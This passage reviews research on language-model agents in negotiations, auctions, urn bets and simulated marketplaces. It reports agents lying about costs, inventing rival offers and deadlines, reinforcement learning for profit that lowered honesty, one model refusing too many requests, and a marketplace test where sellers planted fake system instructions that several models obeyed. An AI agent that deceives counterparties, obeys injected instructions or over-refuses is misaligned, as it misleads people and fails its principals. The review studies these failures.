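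Agents that negotiate over more than a price similarly depend on the first number. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, color and warranty, and each agent had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some negotiations, one or both agents received an accurate ranked list of the other's priorities, so trusting the list was not a mistake.

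In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price closely followed the first price that either agent proposed. The first price was not set at random, so something else might have influenced both prices. The most obvious candidate is how much the buyer or the seller cared about price, but this was only weakly related to the final price.

Here, too, the informed side failed to profit. The researchers scored each outcome from 0, the point at which an agent would rather walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. When only the seller had a list, the buyer's average rose from 0.650 to 0.719, the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

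The models understood the lists. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. By halfway through a negotiation, more than 70% of the informed agents' beliefs about the other side's main priorities were correct. But sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. When the two disagreed about features such as the car model or the warranty, the buyer got the option it preferred in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of under $1,000.

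The sellers' behavior is closer to compliance than to credulity, as those terms are used here, because they gave in even though their beliefs were correct. An instruction to name a demand with every concession did not make the deals more efficient. Among pairs in which both agents had lists, it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

Agents sometimes gain from knowing the other side's price limit. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in a bargaining game in which two agents take turns making, accepting or countering offers for two, four or six messages. In the two-message version, one side names a price and the other can only accept or refuse. When the seller named the price, showing it both sides' price limits raised its average gain in all ten models, compared with telling both sides only whether a deal was possible. When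 the buyer named the price, showing the seller the limits left the seller's gain unchanged or lower in nine of the ten.

Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. In all four models tested, giving exact values and costs only to the buyers lowered the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to the sellers raised it, as textbook theory predicts. An informed agent does well when it can make one firm demand, so its losses in the grocery negotiations probably come from trading concessions over several rounds.

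In the same study, the agent that spoke first usually got the larger share. When both agents knew both limits and had six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers took 74.5% of the surplus if they opened and 32.6% if the buyer did. The agent that opens also makes the last offer in this game, because the sixth message can only accept or reject. That final offer gives it power whatever number it began with, so its larger share may not be due to anchoring. With two messages, the sellers took 97.3% if they opened and 0.4% if the buyer did, roughly what theory predicts for a single final offer.

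### What the false claims did to the price

If opening offers largely settle the price, lies told later in the negotiation may matter little. The clearest lie that Miceli-Barone and colleagues quote is from the bread negotiation. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 wrote that it could not go below $2.30, and the bread sold for $2.30, leaving the buyer only about a quarter of the surplus. The lie could not have affected the price, because the agents sent their offers simultaneously and the deal closed in that same round, so the buyer had bid $2.30 before it could read the claim. The seller's earlier misleading claim that $1.50 barely covered the flour and the time may have had some effect, but the final price was still 5 cents below the midpoint of the opening offers.

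In the banana negotiation, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully revealed that its minimum price was $1.20. The buyer, which had just bid $1.40, raised its bid to $1.55, ignoring information that could have saved it money. It may have expected sellers to exaggerate, or it may have just been continuing to concede.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talk affects the price in a negotiation over a house listed at $240,000. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer could pay $235,000, leaving a surplus of $10,000 to divide. Four OpenAI models negotiated in self-play, 100 times each, either in free text or by exchanging only numbers. The median price was the same in both versions for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and differed by $300 for o4-mini and $500 for GPT-4.1-nano. All four models are older and weaker than those in the grocery experiment.

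In the free-text version, some agents invented an offer from someone else to strengthen their position. o4-mini did so 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people in an earlier study of the same sale. Shah and colleagues do not report the prices in those negotiations separately. Prices differed little between the versions with and without talking, which suggests that the invented offers did not change the typical price much.

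Rare lies could still have cost their victims a lot, because a few bad deals may not show up in a median. The buyers' instructions may also have left little room for persuasion. The paper prints only the instructions for later versions of the sale, which give the buyer a target of $225,000, and buyers on all four models opened at about that price. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini sellers typically sold at exactly their minimum, giving away the whole surplus, while people settled at $230,000, an even split. Sellers on several of the models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions, so they lost by being too open rather than too trusting.

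Erdogan and colleagues reproduce a negotiation in which the seller's lie does affect the buyer's reasoning. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6, but neither knew the other's figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost. In its private reasoning, the seller had calculated that the offer would earn it 2.6 and decided to push for more. The buyer then reasoned privately that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25, citing the seller's statements and counteroffers, and raised its offer to 26. The seller, which had the last message, claimed that this was also below its cost and refused, although accepting would have earned it 3.6.

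The lie didn't win the seller anything, and both principals lost a profitable trade. The buyer was not necessarily credulous. Its instructions stated that costs were equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 100, which makes the chance of a cost above 25 about 94%, so it would have been right to suspect a high cost even if the seller had said nothing. The deal failed because the seller refused a good offer after the buyer had nearly reached its own limit. The researchers caution that this one conversation does not show that the claim changed the buyer's behavior.

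The same study includes two false claims that failed because the other agent objected. In a game of swapping goods, a GPT-5.1 agent described a counteroffer as more balanced although it raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent, which also knew the exact values, challenged the description, and they reached a more even deal. In another game, a Gemini agent disputed GPT-5.1's claim that no beneficial trade existed and secured an exchange with the largest possible total gain. Models can evidently dispute a false claim, at least when they have the figures to test it.

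*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also includes sellers who make false claims. It used an evolutionary search to find which emotions a buyer should express, and when, in 20 sales based on Craigslist listings. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 played buyer and seller in all nine pairings. Some sellers invented deadlines, such as a price rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and others made false claims about an item's condition or the demand for it.

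Long and colleagues don't count these tactics or measure their effect on the price. They attribute the tactics to the search, but the search changed only the buyers' emotions, so any new behavior by the sellers must have been a reaction to the buyers. Whatever the sellers claimed, buyers with the optimized emotions saved more than other buyers in every pairing and almost always closed a deal.

Even a fixed display of anger or disgust often got buyers a better price than stating no emotion. Anger gives the seller no factual claim to believe, although it may hint that the buyer will walk away. A seller that cuts its price in response is either being compliant or trying not to lose the sale.

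None of these agents remembers previous negotiations. In a real market, a seller who lies about costs may meet the same buyer again, and the buyer can learn not to trust the seller. In a one-off game, a liar does not risk losing trust in later deals, and an uninformed agent can judge a speaker's reliability only from what it knows about sellers in general. These experiments therefore test a model's initial trust, not its ability to adjust that trust with experience.

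### Training an agent for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to negotiate using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained a buyer against an unchanged seller, a seller against an unchanged buyer, and a single model that played both roles. They trained each version with two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, and compared the results with the untrained model on about 320 matching negotiations per condition.

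Training largely undid the surprising result of the main experiment. An uninformed buyer kept about 63% of the surplus against an untrained informed seller but about 12% against one trained with GRPO, and it lost money on average against one trained with CISPO. Training had a similar effect when the buyer was the informed side, moving the price in the buyer's favor by about 45% of the surplus. The informed side could use its advantage once trained, so the untrained models' losses seem to come from their bargaining habits.

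The profits came with lower honesty scores, which fell by about 0.35 for the informed buyer, and for the informed seller by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. The researchers had not rewarded lying, but the drop may partly reflect the prices the agents offered rather than what they said. In one example, a trained model sold a 5 kg bag of salt for $6.50 to a copy of itself that could afford only $6.17. In its first message, the seller offered $7.00 and said only that it wanted a fair price that would benefit both parties. The judge gave it 0 for honesty. If the judge treats a greedy offer as a lie, any training that makes an agent greedier will seem to make it less honest.

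The clearest case of harm in the experiment is the CISPO seller, whose average price exceeded the buyer's reservation price by 2.5% of the surplus. Its deal rate was 28 percentage points lower than the untrained seller's, so it gained less from training than the GRPO seller did.

Trust in the seller's claims cannot explain why buyers paid more than their limits. The price is the midpoint of the two offers, and the buyer's bid is never below the seller's ask, so a buyer that pays more than its limit must have bid more than its limit. Even a buyer that believed everything the seller said about its costs should have refused the deal. The credulity scores also support this conclusion, since they rose by 0.46 for buyers facing the GRPO seller but hardly changed (0.02) for buyers facing the CISPO seller, even though the second group lost more.

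Such errors also occur without training. In the bargaining games of Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times in 270 negotiations to accept a deal that would lose it money. In 11 of these cases, the model wrote in its explanation that it should reject the offer. One buyer that valued an item at 41.4 accepted a price of 55 while noting that the gain was negative and that it should refuse. The game software blocked all 13 trades, as a price limit enforced by code would in a real shop.

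A model trained as both buyer and seller became more aggressive when selling than when buying, and it did not settle on an even split. In most conditions, the price moved in the seller's favor. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of the available surplus.

The judge rated the model trained only as a buyer as more credulous than before training. In negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit, its credulity score rose by 0.11 with GRPO and 0.12 with CISPO, and the researchers saw the same effect in about ten separate runs. These increases are small, and the score for the seller's honesty fell by about as much in some of the same comparisons, although the seller's model had not changed. The buyer's credulity did not rise against an informed seller. Where it did rise, the trained buyer paid less than the untrained one, by 21% of the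 surplus with GRPO and 12% with CISPO. It may have stopped arguing with the seller's claims while keeping its bids low.

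## Experiments that measure caution: urn bets, auctions and delay

The grocery negotiations gave the agents little reason to be cautious, because there was always a price that suited both sides and no penalty for taking longer. To observe caution, an experimenter has to give an agent unknown odds, a prize it might lose, or a penalty for waiting.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each color, and the second has an undisclosed mix. A player picks an urn, draws a ball and wins $100 if it is red. Most people pick the first urn, and most pick it again when the prize is for black instead.

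No single estimate of the second urn's contents justifies both choices. Someone who avoids it when red wins because they think it probably has fewer than 50 red balls should choose it when black wins. People who avoid it both times act as though each color had less than an even chance, which is a sign of ambiguity aversion.

Both questions are needed to show this, because a player who suspects that whoever filled the second urn put in too few red balls has a good reason to refuse a bet on red, and ordinary probabilities can explain that refusal. The same suspicion makes sense in a market where the seller knows what is in the box and the buyer does not.

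The size of the prizes also matters, because players who differ in caution could all choose the known urn every time if the prizes are equal. If both urns pay $30 for red, a player who thinks every mix equally likely expects $15 from either, and may take the known urn just to break the tie. A second player, about as cautious as the typical subject in Dembo and colleagues' study, puts a weight of 0.55 on the worst case (no red balls) and 0.45 on the best. It values the unknown urn at $13.50 and would switch if that urn paid more than $33.33. A third player, who follows the maxmin rule and considers every mix possible, values the unknown urn at nothing and would not switch for any prize.

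### What models choose

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a choice between two urns. The models were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1, and Olmo3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. One urn had 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other had 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. The researchers varied the prize and shuffled the order of the options.

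Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The version of Olmo3-7B that answers without writing out its reasoning seemed indifferent, but it was mostly following the order of the options. A score near the middle of the scale can therefore mean that a model did not understand the question.

Because the prize was always for red and always equal, these results fit a model that is cautious, one that is suspicious, or one that breaks ties in favor of the known urn. General risk aversion doesn't explain them, at least in Qwen3-4B. When that model could reason before answering and knew the odds, it chose a gamble over a sure sum almost exactly when the gamble paid more on average. It also showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

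Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used two of Ellsberg's original questions, the bet on red and the bet on black. Using both deals with the problem of suspicion. They tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 and collected 100 answers per question from each, at a setting that lets answers vary. The four most advanced large models in the set, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, gave ambiguity-averse answers all 400 times. Of the six questions about preferences, the ambiguity question was the only one on which all four models gave the typical human answer every time.

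### Could the models be reciting a textbook?

Many economics textbooks and articles describe Ellsberg's urns and usually report that people prefer the urn with known odds. A model trained on those texts might repeat the finding as its own choice, and its answer would then be weak evidence of how it would treat an unfamiliar seller. Four hundred identical answers would be consistent with either recitation or a strong preference.

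The models did not simply copy what people do in famous experiments. GPT-4 gave the answer that expected utility theory recommends 100 times out of 100 on the question about loss aversion, and did the same on a question about impatience, though both effects are at least as well known as Ellsberg's. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences. They conjecture, but did not test, that training on human feedback is partly responsible.

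Tak and colleagues' prompt has fewer balls and smaller prizes than Ellsberg's, but anyone who knows the original would recognize it. An experimenter could disguise the choice as one between two suppliers, one that delivers exactly half its orders on time and another with no record. It would also help to let the player choose the winning color, because a player who chooses by tossing a coin wins half the time whatever the urn contains. A model that still paid extra for the known urn could not be guarding against a stacked one.

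The wording of a prompt can change a model's answers. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as though it felt sad, it avoided the unknown urn slightly more often. When they added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activations, it avoided that urn less often. Telling it to act afraid made it turn down almost every gamble, even at known odds. Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility theory. This made the models' answers only modestly more rational across the whole set of questions.

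### How auctions separate caution from other mistakes

An auction has an advantage over an urn bet because its rules determine how a profit-maximizing bidder should bid, and different failings move bids in different directions.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each have a private valuation that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. One values the item at 80, and the other bids half its own valuation. If the first bidder bids 40, it wins 80% of the time and gains 40 when it wins, an average of 32. A bid of 45 wins more often but gains less when it wins, so it averages 31.5, as does a bid of 35. Bidding half is the best reply to a rival that bids half.

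A bidder that dislikes risk gives up some profit to win more often. Economists often model such a bidder's utility as the square root of its gain, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If both bidders are like this, each bids two thirds of its valuation. The bidder with a valuation of 80 now bids 53.33. It still wins 80% of the time, because its rival also bids more, but its average gain falls from 32 to 21.33.

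In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and this kind of caution doesn't change the best bid. If the item is worth 80 to a bidder, bidding 70 instead of 80 matters only when the best rival bid is between 70 and 80, and the bidder then misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 90 matters only when the best rival bid is between 80 and 90, and the bidder then buys at a loss. Bidding 80 is therefore best however cautious the bidder is, so a different bid points to poor skill.

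| Bidder | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, indifferent to risk | Bids well below its valuation | Bids its valuation |
| Skilled, averse to risk | Bids higher, but still below its valuation | Bids its valuation |
| Takes a small fixed share off its valuation | Bids too high | Bids too low |

### How models bid

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had three copies of the same model bid against each other, with valuations between 0 and 49. They told each bidder that it had one chance and that its top priority was to maximize its expected profit. The best bid in a first-price auction with *n* bidders is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the valuation, or two thirds here.

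The table shows the average distance between the models' bids and the correct ones, as a percentage of the average correct bid. The directions describe only bids that missed by more than 2%.

| Model | First-price error | Usual direction | Second-price error | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | Too high (86%) | 8.7% | Too low (81%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | Too high (98%) | 9.7% | Too high (about two thirds) |
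| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | Too high (90%) | 3.0% | Too low (all) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | None missed by 2% | 0.2% | A single bid missed |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | Too low (82%) | 54.9% | Too low (94%) |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash bid much too high in the first-price auction, as a cautious bidder would. People also overbid, with an average error of about 25% in the benchmark the researchers reconstructed from published experiments. With three bidders, the square-root rule gives a bid of 80% of the valuation, 20% above the correct bid, so the models' errors are in the range that fairly strong risk aversion would produce.

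High-bidding rivals also don't justify the models' high bids. When valuations are spread evenly, bidding two thirds of one's valuation is still the most profitable choice even if both rivals bid 85% of theirs. A bidder that also bids 85% earns about 27% less on average than one that bids two thirds.

The second-price results suggest that caution is not the whole explanation. GPT-4o usually bid too low there, though risk aversion gives it no reason to. A habit of bidding 10% or 15% below its valuation would produce both this error and its overbidding in the first-price auction, because a bid of 85% of the valuation is 15% too low in the second-price auction and 27.5% too high in the first-price one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's second-price errors were mostly bids above its valuation, which caution cannot explain either. Gemini 2.0 Flash fits the cautious pattern best, since it bid far too high in the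 first-price auction but almost correctly in the second-price one, where caution doesn't matter. However, the correct second-price bid may just have been easier to work out.

Changing how an auction is presented helps to tell these explanations apart. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes a version of the second-price auction in which a clock raises the price in small steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. If everyone follows the best strategy, the winner and the price are the same as with sealed bids. Shah, Zhu and colleagues compared the two versions using bidders whose valuations tended to rise and fall together. GPT-4o's error was 10.7% with sealed bids and 0.8% with a clock.

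Describing a sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would leave an imaginary clock auction also improved the bids of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The money at stake was the same, so a preference for safety would not explain the improvement. The description seems to have made the problem easier to solve.

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, showed no caution, possibly because it remembered the theory. In the clock auction, it stated the best strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so the researchers recorded no bids from it. Recalling textbook answers could therefore make a model look cautious in urn bets and perfectly neutral in auctions. The other four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may not make the same errors.

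In a separate test, the researchers showed bidders the results of earlier sealed-bid auctions and found no meaningful learning, so a bidder that habitually overpays would apparently keep doing so.

### The winner's curse

In some auctions, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but their estimates of its value differ. Suppose five dealers bid for a box of old coins that any of them could resell for the same price. Each dealer's estimate is off by up to $3 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the five is $2 too high on average. If every dealer bids its own estimate in a first-price auction, the winner therefore loses $2 on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders. On average, the highest estimate is $1 too high with two dealers and $2.50 too high with eleven.

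This is the closest an auction without talk comes to credulity. Nobody has lied to the dealer, so the term as used here does not strictly apply, but the dealer gives a number too much weight. It forgets that winning is evidence that the other four thought the box was worth less. A dealer who planned for the worst case would bid less and might avoid the loss without understanding its cause.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models on a harsher version of the problem. The item was worth between $20 and $29, and each of three bidders saw its value plus an error of up to $20 either way. By the same arithmetic, the highest of the three estimates was $10 too high on average. All five models did worse in the first-price auction than in the second-price one, as people do. GPT-4o's error was 60% in the first-price auction and 41% in the second-price one.

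GPT-5-mini's errors were 30% and 15% in the two versions, compared with almost none in the auctions with private valuations. The strongest bidder in the study was therefore least accurate when it had to allow for errors in its own information. The evidence is limited because GPT-5-mini made only 30 bids in each version. The researchers interpret the pattern as the winner's curse, but their error measure doesn't distinguish bids that were too high from bids that were too low.

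### Three rounds where one would do

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* includes a supply-chain bargaining game in which delay lowers the value of a deal. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing an order size and a total payment, along with messages. Each side loses between 10% and 60% of the value per round, and both know each other's rate.

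Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 2,160 of these negotiations in self-play. The benchmark is what two fully rational bargainers would do. The table shows the overall results and breaks them down by who opened and how costly delay was. Value is a percentage of the most the two sides could have earned together.

| Negotiations | Agreed | Rounds (benchmark) | Value before the cost of delay | Value after the cost of delay (benchmark) |
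|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.9% | 2.98 (1.25) | 95.4% | 66.2% (96.4%) |
| Buyer opens | 98.4% | 2.97 (1.00) | 94.8% | 66.7% (100%) |
| Seller opens | 99.4% | 2.99 (1.50) | 96.1% | 65.8% (92.9%) |
| Both lose 10% a round | 98.0% | 3.39 (1.25) | 95.2% | 74.7% (97.5%) |
| Buyer loses 60%, seller 10% | 99.3% | 2.63 (1.25) | 95.0% | 61.2% (95.4%) |
| Buyer loses 10%, seller 60% | 98.9% | 2.82 (1.25) | 95.5% | 65.3% (96.7%) |

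Before counting losses from delay, the agents fell 4.6 percentage points short of the maximum. Failed negotiations accounted for 1.1 of those points, deals that lost money for one side accounted for 0.6, and contracts with the wrong order size accounted for most of the rest. Delay widened the shortfall by another 29 points.

Caution is unlikely to explain the delay. A cautious agent that fears losing a deal should settle early, like the seller in the earlier example who lowers his price in small steps, but these agents settled late. They also didn't face unknown odds, because the prompt gave them the probability of each level of demand and the exact cost of waiting.

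The opening offers suggest that sellers inferred poorly. In the benchmark, a seller opens with an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer answers with a smaller order, so the reply reveals the buyer's type. Sellers in the experiment opened with 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint of 40 and 80, a quantity that suits neither buyer. A seller guarding against the worst case would probably have opened with about 40.

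Buyers did better when they opened. High-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand ones for 41.6, so the seller could infer almost everything it needed to know from the request. It should then have accepted a sensible offer in the first round, but these negotiations took just as long. The two sides were presumably haggling over the payment, opening with ambitious offers and conceding gradually, much like the grocery agents, which does no harm when extra rounds carry no penalty.

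The agents responded only weakly to losses from delay. When the buyer lost 60% of its value each round instead of 10%, negotiations were only about three quarters of a round shorter. Removing these losses from both the prompt and the payoffs raised the average length from 3.39 rounds to 4.02. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made it settle sooner and did not significantly change how the two sides divided the gains, which fits miscalculation better than a preference for waiting.

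In another test, the buyer lost 10% a round to delay, but the researchers told some buyers' agents, and the sellers' agents facing them, that the loss was 30% or 60%. Buyers using five of the nine models earned more on average when the prompt overstated the loss. If these buyers had been settling too early out of caution, overstating the loss should have reduced their earnings. The researchers picked the best figure for each model after seeing the results, so the gains are probably somewhat exaggerated. Overstating the loss did not raise any model's earnings as a seller when its true loss was also 10%.

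Some of the delay was profitable for one side. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out for 2.46 rounds and made $931 on average before the cost of delay. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, it settled after 2.03 rounds and made $680. If each round reduces the seller's profit by 10%, the extra waiting takes away about 4% of GPT-5.2's profit, and it still earns more than GPT-5-mini. If each round reduces profit by 60%, the extra waiting takes away about a third, and GPT-5-mini earns more.

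In practice, a round of messages between agents takes seconds. The researchers regard the discounting as a stress test, not an estimate of what firms lose. The 66.2% figure would describe a real business only if each round involved a delay or a risk, such as waiting for a manager's approval or the chance that the other side buys elsewhere.

Agents can also wait when the rules reward waiting. In a simulated marketplace like eBay, Shah, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o bidders placed 63% of decisive bids in the last scheduled period when the auction had a fixed end, but 7% when late bids extended it. Bidders that feared missing out would have bid early under both rules.

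### Caution in answers and caution in trade

The urn, auction and supply-chain studies mostly tested different models, so their results can't be compared directly to tell whether a firm could use a short questionnaire about urns to predict how a model will trade. However, Tak and colleagues also asked their models to price everyday goods such as a mug, a notebook and an umbrella. The models gave the most they would pay for an item they did not own in one version, and the least they would accept for an item they had just received in the other.

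All the models would sell an item for less than they would pay for it, whereas people usually ask more for something they own than they would pay. Qwen3-4B, which nearly always avoided the unknown urn, would pay $7.89 on average and sell for $5.17. A dealer who sold it an item at the first price and bought it back at the second would make $2.72 and could repeat the trade.

Caution does not explain this gap, because an agent that values an uncertain item by its worst case would name the same price as a buyer and as an owner. The researchers suspected that the model saw selling as getting rid of something unwanted, so they told it that it had received the item as a gift and that someone wanted to buy it. It then asked for $4.13, still far below its buying price. They suggest that training for helpfulness may lead models to name prices that seem fair to the other person, which would be closer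 to compliance. These are stated prices, and nobody traded with the model.

Qwen3-4B required a smaller reward to accept a longer delay, whereas the larger Qwen3-8B required a bigger one, as people do. A model can evidently avoid unknown odds consistently and still make unreasonable choices about delays.

In the auctions, GPT-5-mini bid as theory predicts for a risk-neutral profit maximizer. In another study, Li and Shi found that the same model refused too many requests. A firm that had seen only the auction results would not have expected this.

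## Simulated marketplaces with many buyers and sellers

In the bargaining games and auctions, the researchers chose whom each agent dealt with. An agent in an open market also has to find sellers, check which of them have what its principal wants, and decide when to stop looking. It can lose money at each of these steps, sometimes without anyone lying to it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulates a market that includes all of these steps. Every customer and every business has its own language-model agent. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another, and the larger markets have 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent can search for businesses, send messages and pay. A business's agent answers questions and sends priced proposals. A search returns only names and descriptions,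 so the customer's agent usually has to ask about prices and amenities such as parking.

### More options, worse purchases

One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Bansal and colleagues value a satisfied request at twice the average price of the items, and a purchase missing any requested item or amenity is worth nothing. If the flautas cost $11 on average, the whole request is worth $22 to the customer. An agent that pays $11 at a suitable restaurant gains the customer $11, and one that pays $13 gains $9. An agent that pays $9 at a restaurant without live music loses the customer $9. Their measure of consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers.

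When the search returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did worse but, apparently helped by asking questions, still beat a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored amenities.

In the restaurant market, the total fell as the number of search results rose from three to 100. The smallest drop was 4.3%, with GPT-4o. The total fell by 44% with GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Higher prices alone probably can't explain the larger drops, because a customer who pays $13 for the flautas instead of $9 gains only 31% less. Many agents were probably buying from restaurants that lacked something the customer had asked for, or not buying at all. The total doesn't distinguish between the two,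 so it can't show whether the agents were careless or overcautious.

Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many the search returned, though Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. Models that contacted more businesses did not do better. The agents tended to accept early proposals, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that talking to many unsuitable businesses fills an agent's context window and makes a poor proposal more likely to arrive early.

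### False claims and planted instructions

In another test, a business put manipulative text in its own description, and the researchers counted the payments it received, out of a maximum of three. They compared five kinds of manipulation with an honest description.

Three of the five tactics rely on false claims. A business could make up awards and certificates, make up customer reviews and claims of popularity, or frighten customers with stories about its competitors' hygiene. Two small open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, made more payments to businesses that used the first two. GPT-4o also paid more to businesses that used tactics of this sort. Bansal and colleagues do not identify any model as especially prone to the frightening stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored all three tactics.

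The other two kinds are planted instructions, which a seller writes to look as if they came from the system running the agent. The simpler version tells customers' agents to choose the business. The stronger version adds a fake emergency and warns them away from competitors. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B followed such instructions, often sending every payment to the business that planted them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger version in the restaurant market. Sonnet 4.5 resisted both. Qwen3-14B completed so few purchases that its results are weak evidence about manipulation.

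An agent that pays more because it believes in an invented award is credulous. Following a planted instruction is closer to compliance, because the agent need not believe anything about the food, although it may have been fooled about who was speaking. The stronger version contains both a command and false claims about competitors, so an agent that avoids those competitors may be obeying the command or believing the claims.

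Raising the price would help to separate persuaded agents from those that are simply obeying. If an award makes a meal seem $3 better, a persuaded agent should pay up to $3 more for it and buy elsewhere if the price rises further. An obeying agent should keep buying at almost any price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) uses a similar method for marketing cues, measuring each by the price premium it can offset. It found that models' responses to these cues were only partly alike. It also cautions that the premium depends on how sensitive a model is to price, so one that is barely sensitive to it will seem to pay a lot for any cue.

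*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) also expresses the effects of cues as equivalent price changes. In its tests of product recommendations, a claim of authority helped a product about as much as a 15.3% price improvement, evidence of popularity as much as 7.4%, and an appeal to fear of loss only 0.9%. The models differed widely. The study's 95% confidence interval for the success rate of claims of authority was 24% to 85% for Claude and 97.5% to 100% for Gemini.

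This seems to conflict with Gemini's resistance to invented awards in the simulated market. The studies may have used different versions of Gemini, and their tasks differ. An agent that must find a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating can use those requirements to choose, and an award doesn't change whether a restaurant meets them.

A model can also trust a cue over better evidence. In an example from *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 first chose the best of several products, citing its three-layer construction and how it handled heat. After the researchers added a counterfeit popularity label to an inferior product, the model switched to that product, treating the label as a sign of quality. Giving a popularity label some weight is reasonable because such labels carry some information in real shops, but the model was mistaken to let it outweigh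 the specifications it had already used to identify the better product.

### Taking the first offer

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the order of the options affects an agent's choice. When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the third one 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

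The order in which proposals arrived mattered much more. Every model favored the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but some ratios fall outside that range. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Where a model never chose the third proposal, the ratio has no finite value.

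These ratios compare how often agents chose each proposal and don't measure how much quality they gave up. If the proposals were equally good, as the businesses in the search-results test were, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one and saved time. The bias hurts the customer when the first proposal is worse than a later one. The losses from longer search results are consistent with this, but several other things could have caused them.

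An agent might stop searching for any of three reasons. An agent with shallow search stops because it has found something acceptable. A credulous agent stops because it believes the seller's claim that the offer is the best available. A cautious agent stops because it doesn't know what other sellers charge or whether the offer will still be there later.

Suppose a customer needs a plumber, and getting each additional quote takes $4.50 worth of time. If quotes are equally likely to be anywhere between $100 and $200, a customer with a $130 quote has a 30% chance of beating it with the next one, by $15 on average. Another quote therefore saves $4.50 on average, which equals the value of the time spent. The customer should accept any quote of $130 or less and keep looking otherwise, so they will accept the first quote 30% of the time.

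A cautious agent that doesn't know local prices might plan for the worst case it considers possible, such as quotes that run from $140 to $240. It would then accept any quote up to $170. If quotes really run from $100 to $200, it takes the first quote 70% of the time. Nishimura and Ozaki proved a general version of this result for job seekers in 2004. Workers who are less confident about the odds of finding good wages accept lower offers.

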